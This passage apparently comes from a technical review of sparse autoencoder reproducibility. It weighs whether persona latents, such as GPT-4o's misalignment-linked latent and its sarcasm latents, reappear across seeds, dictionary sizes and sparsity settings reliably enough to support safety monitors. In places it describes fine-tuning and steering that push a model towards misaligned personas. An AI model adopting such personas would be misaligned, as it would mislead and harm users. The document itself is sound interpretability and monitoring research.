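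An average over ordinary text could understate the importance of a persona latent. Suppose a villain latent fires on one token in 100,000, and switching it off raises the prediction loss on that token by one unit. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001, though the latent might strongly affect the model's behaviour when active. The masking test shows that unstable latents as a group matter little to general prediction, but it can't show that a particular one is unimportant. Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise either, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they span similar regions of activation space in different runs.

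### Why the headline figures differ

The studies differ in their SAEs as well as in what they count as agreement.

| Study | Model and activations | Latents | Training tokens | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward output | 32,768 | 8 billion | Share matched by both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | Average decoder similarity | 0.82 |
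| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | Average share matched by decoder alone | 75% |

The 0.82 is an average similarity and doesn't mean that 82% of latents recur. The average would be about 0.82 if 39% of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest fell just short of the 0.7 needed to count as a match. It would also be 0.82 if every pair had that similarity, and then all of them would match. So the score is compatible with any share of matches from about 39% to 100%.

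The difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's data, similarity averaged 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and 0.33 for the others. The overall average must lie between these values, so their SAEs would probably have scored below 0.72 on Song and colleagues' measure too. One reason for the remaining gap is that Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each design and reported the one with the highest consistency. An SAE tuned for something else could well score lower.

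Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% is more directly comparable to the 42%, since both are the average share of one SAE's latents that appear in another. But they matched only decoder directions, which is a weaker requirement. Their dictionary was also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their latents. None of these comparisons shows how much each cause contributes to the difference.

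Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is not enough to show that two SAEs share a latent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that both matchings can pick the same partner for a latent even when neither similarity is high. A study that counted these matches without a similarity threshold would report a larger shared fraction from the same SAEs.

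The amount of training data can also change the result. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with much less data, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

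Dead latents, which almost never fire, are unlikely to learn similar directions in two runs, so including them lowers the average similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly unrelated, a sign that they collapsed during training. Its results are also easier to compare with those of other studies because it reports three measures for the same SAEs: average nearest-neighbour similarity, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.7, and the share that meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

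Dead latents might also help explain why two groups got different results for SAEs with an L1 penalty. These SAEs were among the least consistent in Song and colleagues' tests, where they had more dead latents than TopK SAEs, but they were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests.

### How many retrainings a single persona latent needs

Song and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a reliable average over a whole dictionary, because each comparison covers thousands of latents. But a single persona latent either reappears or doesn't in each retraining, so each run adds only one observation about it.

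Suppose a latent has a true reappearance rate $p$, and the retrainings use independent seeds. The chance that it reappears in all of $n$ retrainings is $p^n$. If it does, the lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a latent reappears in all five of five retrainings, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reappearance rate is $0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$. Five reappearances therefore support only the claim that the latent appears in at least about 55% of all runs.

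| Retrainings, all successful | Lowest rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears at a rate of at least 0.95. Supporting a true rate that high takes 59 retrainings if the latent reappears in all of them, and 93 if it is missing from one. Even with their 96 SAEs, if a latent barely qualifies as stable, reappearing in 91 out of 95 cases, the result supports a true rate of only about 0.9 or more.

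The SAE in which researchers first found the latent doesn't count as a success, because they chose the latent from it. Five retrainings therefore means six SAEs. Comparing every pair of the six would give 15 comparisons, but these are not independent, because each SAE appears in five of them.

Such a test would be practical for a small model. Song and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in under two days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, so 59 retrainings would take less than 118 GPU-days. The same test on Wang and colleagues' much larger GPT-4o SAE would take far more compute.

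Knowing how latents behave in general can make a few retrainings more informative. Suppose a persona latent is typical of a dictionary like Gerasimov and colleagues', where 52% of latents are stable. Assume that stable latents reappear 99% of the time, that the 10% classed as unstable almost never do, and that the reappearance rates of the other 38% are spread evenly between 5% and 95%. A latent that reappears in all five of five retrainings then has about a 90% chance of being stable, up from 52% before the test. These assumptions are approximate, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the persona latent is typical.

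### Whether average rates apply to a latent chosen for its effect

Wang and colleagues selected latent #10 because it steered the original GPT-4o towards misalignment more strongly than any other latent they tested. This selection could make it more or less likely to recur than an average latent.

The masking test is one reason to expect a higher rate, since stable latents contributed more to GPT-2's predictions. The text that activates each group is another. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics. A persona latent that fires on many different words looks more like a typical stable latent than an unstable one. One stable latent responded to phrases describing characters and their roles in stories or films. It seems to track a topic rather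 than a persona, but it suggests that latents related to characters can recur.

A persona latent could have a large steering effect but contribute little to ordinary prediction, or the reverse. The experimenter chooses the steering strength and often applies it to tokens where the latent would not normally be active, whereas the masking test measures what latents do at their natural strength. Persona latents may also be rare in general text, and rare latents tend to recur less across runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which many latents without a counterpart fired more often than those found in every run.

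The search for a toxic direction can also introduce selection bias. If the direction is a slightly different mixture in each dictionary, the search will favour a dictionary whose mixture happens to steer well. A second SAE might have a recognisable counterpart with a weaker effect. Such differences can be large. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested how much of a known causal effect the directions from 15 SAEs could reproduce in a model trained on astronomical data. All 15 did better than random directions, but changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. That setting is far from language-model personas, but the result is a reason not to estimate a persona's causal effect from a single SAE.

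Dictionary size is another reason for caution, because Wang and colleagues' SAE has 16 times as many latents as the Llama SAEs that shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. The published averages are a reasonable first guess at how likely a persona latent is to reappear, but they can't replace retraining the SAE that contains it.

Testing persona latents as a group would take fewer runs. Retraining the SAEs for Vetter and colleagues' four models once would give one observation for each of their 25 effective latents. If 20 of the latents reappeared, the average rate for such latents would probably lie between about 59% and 93%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because related latents in the same SAE may appear or disappear together. The test would show whether latents selected for their effects recur more often than average, but it would not establish that any single latent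 recurs reliably.

A test that retrains the SAE with a different random seed should record more than decoder similarity. The new SAE could contain a latent that steers the model in the same way as the original but has a similarity of only 0.6 to it, and the usual rule would count the original as missing. It could also contain a latent that has a similarity of 0.9 but fires on different text, making it useless for a monitor. Repeating the steering test and comparing when the two latents fire would reveal both cases.

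### Shared seeds in public collections

Public collections contain many SAEs for the same model, but these SAEs are not necessarily independent, so comparing them can't always replace retraining. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its results probably depended on the shared seed.

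Two SAEs that start from the same weights can learn similar latents because of that shared starting point, so their similarity is little evidence that an SAE with different starting weights would learn the same latents. For example, if a researcher found the same villain latent in two Gemma Scope SAEs with different sparsity settings, that would be some evidence that the latent doesn't depend on the sparsity setting, but not that it doesn't depend on the seed.

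The index numbers of matched latents can help show whether two SAEs of the same size started independently. If they did, a latent and its match should have the same index only by chance, in about one pair across the whole dictionary. If hundreds of matched pairs share an index, the SAEs almost certainly had a common start. A lack of such pairs is weaker evidence of independence, since whoever released the SAEs could have reordered the latents after training.

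Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, varied the seed but gave all their SAEs the same tokens in the same order, so their figures measure only the effect of the starting weights. Retraining an SAE on a new sample of text would add another source of variation, and fewer latents might recur.

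## Changing the dictionary size

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, and a different choice can change what the latents represent. Most of the evidence on dictionary size concerns latents in general, so applying it to personas is an inference. The exception is a group of sarcasm latents in GPT-4o, which may be a single feature that a very large dictionary has split into several.

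### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported feature splitting in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one of their examples. A small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters.

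Splitting lets an SAE describe a token with fewer latents, since one latent for "digit in base64" can replace separate latents for digits and base64. Dorrell argues that splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept, because an optimal dictionary would split a hierarchy even if the model represented every level of it.

Dorrell also worked out when an extra latent stops being useful under an L1 penalty. Suppose the SAE's reconstruction of an activation is off by a vector of length $r$. A new latent that points along this vector, with strength $z$, changes the loss on that activation from $r^2$ to

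$$(r - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

For small $z$, the new latent changes the loss by about $(\lambda - 2r)z$, so it helps only if the reconstruction error $r$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Splitting can continue until the SAE reconstructs every activation to within $\lambda/2$. On artificial data in the shape of a cross, splitting stopped early, and only four of 30 latents ever became active. Language-model activations are far more varied, so splitting could continue well beyond the dictionary sizes that researchers have tried. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they also gain from combined latents.

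### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary could contain finer versions of a smaller one's latents, or latents for things the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish these cases. They wanted to know whether SAE latents are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trains eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also uses two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Its stitching method inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent.

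If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a "sarcastic" direction, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it correctly. An inserted sarcasm latent adds another 3, so the reconstruction has 6 where it should have 3. Such a latent, which Leask and colleagues called a reconstruction latent, can replace the smaller SAE's matching latents but can't be added alongside them without raising the error.

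Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by similarity. On GPT-2, latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with those of every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error when inserted into it. For the Gemma SAEs, the cut-off was about 0.4, so it is not universal.

When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, whereas the full larger SAE had an error 18% lower. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. On text containing that phrase, error was 22% higher than on other text for the smaller SAE and 13% higher for the larger one.

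Leask and colleagues linked every pair of the remaining latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit, which almost always reduced the number of active latents. By inserting novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

Differences between seeds can't explain most of this. Between two of their SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, compared with 57% when the dictionary doubled. A TopK SAE like the one for GPT-4o would need its own control, because Paulo and Belrose found that two TopK SAEs of the same size can share less than half of their latents under a stricter rule.

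Because of the novel latents, a character may be represented in the model even if a small dictionary has no latent for it. If an SAE with 16,000 latents has none for "villain", a larger one may still have one.

### Decomposing latents with a second SAE

Some latents in the larger SAEs seemed to be combinations, because each was close to several latents in a smaller one. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

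A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether these breakdowns were informative, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each part's direction with the closest one from such an SAE made the decompositions only slightly less accurate.

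Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that large ones contain latents that can be divided further. They doubt that any single size gives a canonical list of features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

The meta-SAE results are limited evidence that latents are divisible. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a substantial part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. Describing a direction with a few parts also doesn't show that the model builds it from those parts. Sparsity can make an SAE merge a general direction into a more specific latent, and the meta-SAE may just be undoing that merger. If a meta-SAE split GPT-4o's toxic persona latent into "quotation", "violence" and "contempt", the model might still use the whole direction as one variable.

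### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary avoids some splitting, but an SAE with too few latents to give each feature its own can mix correlated features into the same latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and traced it to the reconstruction error.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. Call the features "sarcastic" and "villain", although the original example has no such labels. Sarcasm occurs on 25% of tokens, and villainy occurs on a fifth of those tokens and nowhere else. Both have strength 1. If the latent's direction is tilted from "sarcastic" towards "villain" by an angle $\varphi$, and its strength is always the best possible, the average squared error without an offset is

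$$E(\varphi) = 0.3 - \big(0.25\cos^2\varphi + 0.1\cos\varphi\sin\varphi + 0.05\sin^2\varphi\big).$$

With no tilt, the error is 0.05, because the latent misses villainy on 5% of tokens. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\tan 2\varphi = 0.5$, a tilt of about 13 degrees. The best latent is therefore mostly sarcasm, with about a quarter as much villainy mixed in. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained had the same proportions.

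A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in this case because the villain component didn't make the latent fire on more tokens. If villainy also occurred without sarcasm but was correlated with it, a strong enough penalty could prevent the mixing. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the missing one. A villain latent in a small SAE could therefore include a negative helpfulness component, and steering with it would suppress helpfulness as well as add villainy.

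Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, while feature absorption gets worse as it grows. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If the old latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. The hedging score is the average movement of the old decoder directions along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions.

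On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined as dictionary size increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. A latent added to one SAE with 8,192 latents fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most to it had tracked "rel", the HTML attribute used for such links.

Wang and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4o has 32 times as many latents as the largest in this experiment, but GPT-4o may also have many more features than Gemma-2-2B. Comparing dictionaries by cosine similarity would reveal little about hedging, because a latent tilted 13 degrees from the pure direction still has a similarity of 0.97 with it, far above the usual threshold of 0.7. A persona latent could therefore appear at every dictionary size while the amount of another trait mixed into it changed.

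### Agreement between seeds at different sizes

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learned a smaller proportion of the same features as the dictionary size increased. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. One might expect the opposite if larger dictionaries came closer to a true list of features.

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained less uniform results with TopK SAEs of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, trained at three layers of three models. The table shows results for the smallest and largest sizes, with the same limits for unstable (5%) and stable (95%) latents as in their main experiment.

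| Model | Layer | Unstable: 16,384 latents | Unstable: 65,536 | Stable: 16,384 | Stable: 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
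| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

As the dictionary grew, the unstable share fell at the earliest layer tested in every model and rose at the latest one. At the middle layers, the ones used in most persona studies, it fell slightly in GPT-2 but rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B and from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M. The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, which broadly agrees with Paulo and Belrose.

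Larger dictionaries contained many more stable latents in every setting, even where the stable share fell. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the share fell from 44.7% of 16,384 latents to 43.2% of 65,536, but the number rose from about 7,300 to about 28,300. Even in the worst case, layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the number grew from about 8,400 to 20,700. A low average at a large size is not a reason to assume that the latents of a smaller dictionary have become unstable. Testing that would require matching latents across sizes, which neither sweep did.

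### Whether splitting follows a real hierarchy

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did match latents across sizes and reached a more optimistic conclusion than Leask and colleagues. They assume that a model has a fixed set of atomic features and that each activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them. They also assume that the features occur in varied combinations and have well-separated directions, which is similar to what the classical uniqueness theorems assume. They prove that no well-separated dictionary of any size can reproduce all the activations with fewer than $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary that reproduces them exactly must use at least $2K$ active latents on some activation.

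If the ratio of sarcasm to villainy varies, an SAE with a "sarcastic villain" latent needs another latent to correct it, so the combined latent no longer saves anything. Combined latents could still help Leask and colleagues' larger SAEs, because real traits may occur in fairly constant ratios and an SAE's reconstruction does not have to be exact.

Peng and colleagues also show that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are atomic features should recover the most prevalent ones, if the sparsity level is right and the loss is close to its minimum. A larger dictionary should keep these latents and add rarer ones. If features form a hierarchy, a general feature may disappear as the dictionary grows, then return at a larger size alongside its more specific versions.

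One study compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and biological species), the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. However, some general latents disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

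This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a general latent and a specific one that fires only alongside it, but the two theories use different objectives. Dorrell studied an L1 penalty, which always rewards smaller total strength. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries that may all use $K$ latents per activation, with no reward for using fewer. Whether a general persona latent returns in a very large SAE may therefore depend on the sparsity rule as well as the SAE's size.

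Other evidence suggests that some splits follow no meaningful hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The model's activations carry a two-valued attribute for position, but an SAE spread it across at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of sentences with no recognisable theme. *Tree SAE* (2026) states the more common view that enlarging an SAE makes splitting worse, leaving fragments such as "punctuation mark and comma" with no general punctuation latent.

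Peng and colleagues' results are good evidence that splitting need not be permanent, but they studied embedding models rather than chat models, and none of their three hierarchies consisted of characters. A hierarchy of personas may also be less clear-cut than one of species, since a speaker can be sarcastic to different degrees and in several ways at once.

### The sarcasm latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues may have found a persona split across several latents. Their ten selected latents include three sarcastic personas and a fourth latent, #340, that also relates to sarcasm. The decoder directions of these four are the most similar of the ten, but they are clearly different.

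| Latent | What activates it most in web text | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately terrible advice | 73 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Third-person reports of sarcastic remarks | 45 |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines spoken by characters | 47 |
| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | 795 |

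Similar directions alone can't settle whether these are distinct characters. Suppose two latents share a sarcasm component of strength $s$, and each also has a component of its own of strength $t$, perpendicular to the rest. Their cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2},$$

which is 0.5 when the two strengths are equal. The formula is the same whether $t$ stands for a setting, such as fiction, or for the personality of a particular character.

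In chat logs, latents #89, #31 and #55 all respond most strongly to instructions to be sarcastic and to the answers that follow, which suggests that they represent a single feature. In web text, they differ mainly in whether they respond to sarcasm in advice, reporting or fiction. A dictionary of 2.1 million latents is large enough to have a separate latent for each.

The evidence that these personas are distinct is behavioural. Steering with #31 makes GPT-4o give factually wrong answers, while #55 is the most effective at producing absurd or satirical ones. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice makes #31 and #55 more active, whereas subtly wrong advice tends to activate a latent for understatement. But the latents could also behave differently if each just combined sarcasm with a setting. Steering with "sarcasm in fiction" adds fiction as well as sarcasm, and the fiction alone might make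 answers more absurd.

Latents #89, #31 and #55 look more like one sarcastic manner divided by setting than like three characters. The case for including #340 is weaker, because its activation rises much less on the fine-tuning data and its examples concern a particular kind of content. Monitoring the group together would be safer, since any one latent could miss sarcasm in another setting.

Retraining at the same size with new seeds would test whether the divisions are arbitrary. If other runs divided sarcasm by topic or by tone, the current three latents would be artifacts of one run. If the same three appeared again, they could still be artifacts of the method, because the training objective favors splitting in every run.

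Retraining SAEs at different dictionary sizes could test whether size caused the division into three latents. Each size would need several seeds, with the same activations and sparsity level throughout. One size might be 131,000 latents, a sixteenth of the original number, and another 8.4 million, four times the original. If all three latents also appeared in the small dictionary, the large size could not have caused the division. If a single sarcasm latent replaced them, either the large dictionary had split one feature or the small one had merged three by hedging.

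To distinguish between these, researchers could rebuild the three original directions from a few of the small SAE's latents, much as Leask and colleagues did with their meta-SAE. If "sarcasm" plus "fiction" reproduced nearly all of #55, and similar pairs reproduced the other two, the three latents would be combinations. If a large part of each direction remained unexplained, the three latents would be more likely to have content of their own. Leask and colleagues' decompositions left 45% of the variance unexplained, so researchers would have to compare the remainder with that of ordinary latents from the same SAE.

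The larger dictionary would also test the explanation. If sarcasm is one feature that the SAE splits by setting, the three latents should split into narrower ones, or a general sarcasm latent should return, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. If the three latents represent distinct characters, all three should persist with nearly the same directions.

Only OpenAI can run this test on GPT-4o, but other researchers could try it on an open model. Arditi and Chen's SAE for Qwen2.5-7B, with 131,072 latents, has a sarcasm latent that they selected for its link to misalignment. Training an SAE with two million latents on the same activations would show whether that latent reappears or splits into separate latents for sarcastic advice, reported sarcasm and sarcasm in fiction.

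## Changing the sparsity level and the activation function

Besides the dictionary size, the person training an SAE chooses how many latents can be active on a token and which activation function enforces that limit. These choices affect which directions the SAE learns and how often other runs learn the same ones. The evidence comes from spelling tasks, synthetic data and studies of latents in general, so applying it to persona features is an inference.

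### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose a model represents sarcasm with a direction $p$, present on 10% of tokens. On 2% of all tokens, the sarcasm is deliberately terrible advice, and the model adds a perpendicular direction $c$. Both directions have length 1 and strength 1, so every activation is $0$, $p$ or $p+c$. Two dictionaries rebuild these activations exactly.

| Dictionary | Active latents on plain sarcasm (8% of tokens) | Active latents on sarcastic advice (2%) | Average active latents per token | Average L1 cost |
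|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.108 |

The second dictionary's L1 penalty is $0.08 + 0.02\sqrt2 \approx 0.108$, because $p+c$ has length $\sqrt2$. Both dictionaries have zero error, so even a very small penalty weight favours the second one, in which the "sarcastic advice" latent has absorbed the sarcasm direction. The general sarcasm latent then detects only 80% of the sarcasm. It never fires on text that isn't sarcastic, so its strongest examples would show no errors.

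The encoder can easily produce this gap. If the sarcasm latent's encoder row is $p - c$, its response is 1 to plain sarcasm and $1 - 1 = 0$ to sarcastic advice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proved that an SAE can move gradually from the first kind of dictionary to the second. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout and the penalty falls at every step, so nothing along this path would stop training from reaching full absorption.

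Their proof covers one family of dictionaries, but in this example no exact dictionary with directions of length 1 has a lower L1 penalty than the absorbed dictionary. The strengths of such directions can't add up to less than the length of the vector they rebuild, and the absorbed dictionary reaches that minimum on every token.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAEs absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

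Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both features at full strength, and it did not fire at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features. A persona monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore miss cases where the latent still fires.

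### Absorption in trained SAEs

The best-documented case in a language model concerns spelling. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". Another latent fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for an initial S (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations), about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when the team first removed the S component from the latent.

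The team then found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. They counted a case when the probe detected a letter correctly, the letter's main latents were all inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest ablation effect. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 35% of the probe's correct detections and were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

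These rates could be too low or too high. Chanin and colleagues expect them to be too low, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. Shi and colleagues note that the method uses hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which the model has moved the letter information to another token.

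In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall, so they rarely fired wrongly but missed many cases. This pattern tended to reverse in SAEs with many active latents. If persona latents behave the same way, a monitor that uses a very sparse SAE would give few false alarms but miss many cases. A latent's top examples would show its high precision but not the misses, because they include only text on which it fired.

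Whether absorption is an error depends on what the SAE is meant to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated features. If GPT-4o stores sarcastic advice as a single variable, $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ is the correct direction, even though a person would describe it as two traits. The sparsity penalty would lead the SAE to that direction whether or not the model merged the traits, so finding it in an SAE is not evidence that the model uses it.

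Training may also fail to reach the dictionary that the penalty favors. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The number of features that occurred only alongside a partner varied. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that merged two of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 SAEs trained in a more usual way also produced no full recoveries or mergers.

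These SAEs had about 75 to 123 active latents per input, counting even tiny activations, whereas the data had only four to eight active features. They had more active latents than dimensions, so their codes were hardly sparse. Plascencia's result is good evidence against assuming that training finds the best solution, but weaker evidence about SAEs that allow only a few active latents. The match to the true features also depended on the strength of the penalty, and was closest at the second highest of the five values.

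### What happens when too few latents can be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 mixes features together. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

Suppose a token contains a villain direction with strength 2 and a perpendicular sarcasm direction with strength 1, but only one latent can be active. The villain latent fires because its feature is stronger, and the reconstruction misses the sarcasm, for a squared error of 1. Now tilt the villain latent slightly towards sarcasm, by adding $\varepsilon$ times the sarcasm direction and rescaling to length 1. The errors become

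$$E_{\text{both}} = \frac{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}, \qquad E_{\text{villain only}} = \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error on tokens with both traits falls from 1 to 0.63, while the error on tokens with villainy alone rises from 0 to 0.04. For small tilts, the decrease is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the increase to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error even if the two traits rarely occur together.

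Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved this for any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate, the true dictionary is not a local optimum, so training will move away from it regardless of the starting point.

According to the proof, a latent should always add some of the missing feature. In the experiments, however, latents gained a negative component of features that were negatively correlated with their own, and they did not mix in uncorrelated features. The difference may come from the learned offsets, which the proof leaves out.

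The effect was large in a synthetic test with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE's error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures. Starting training at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features. Starting at 2 and raising it to 11 did not, because the later training failed to undo the early mixtures.

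These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to prefer the one with the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Later evidence from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, also counts against this practice, because the SAE type with the best reconstruction did not represent the features best.

A strong penalty can also make an SAE drop specific latents and keep only a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this saves cost if the penalty $\lambda$ applies to the number of active latents. Suppose $k$ related features are present, and each consists of a shared direction plus a distinct part of length $\alpha$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

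$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two forms of sarcasm present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. If only one form is ever present, the shared latent is never the better option. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but they distinguish it from the missed activations that Chanin and colleagues measured. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. Personas that rarely appear together should therefore keep their own latents, while overlapping styles might end up sharing one.

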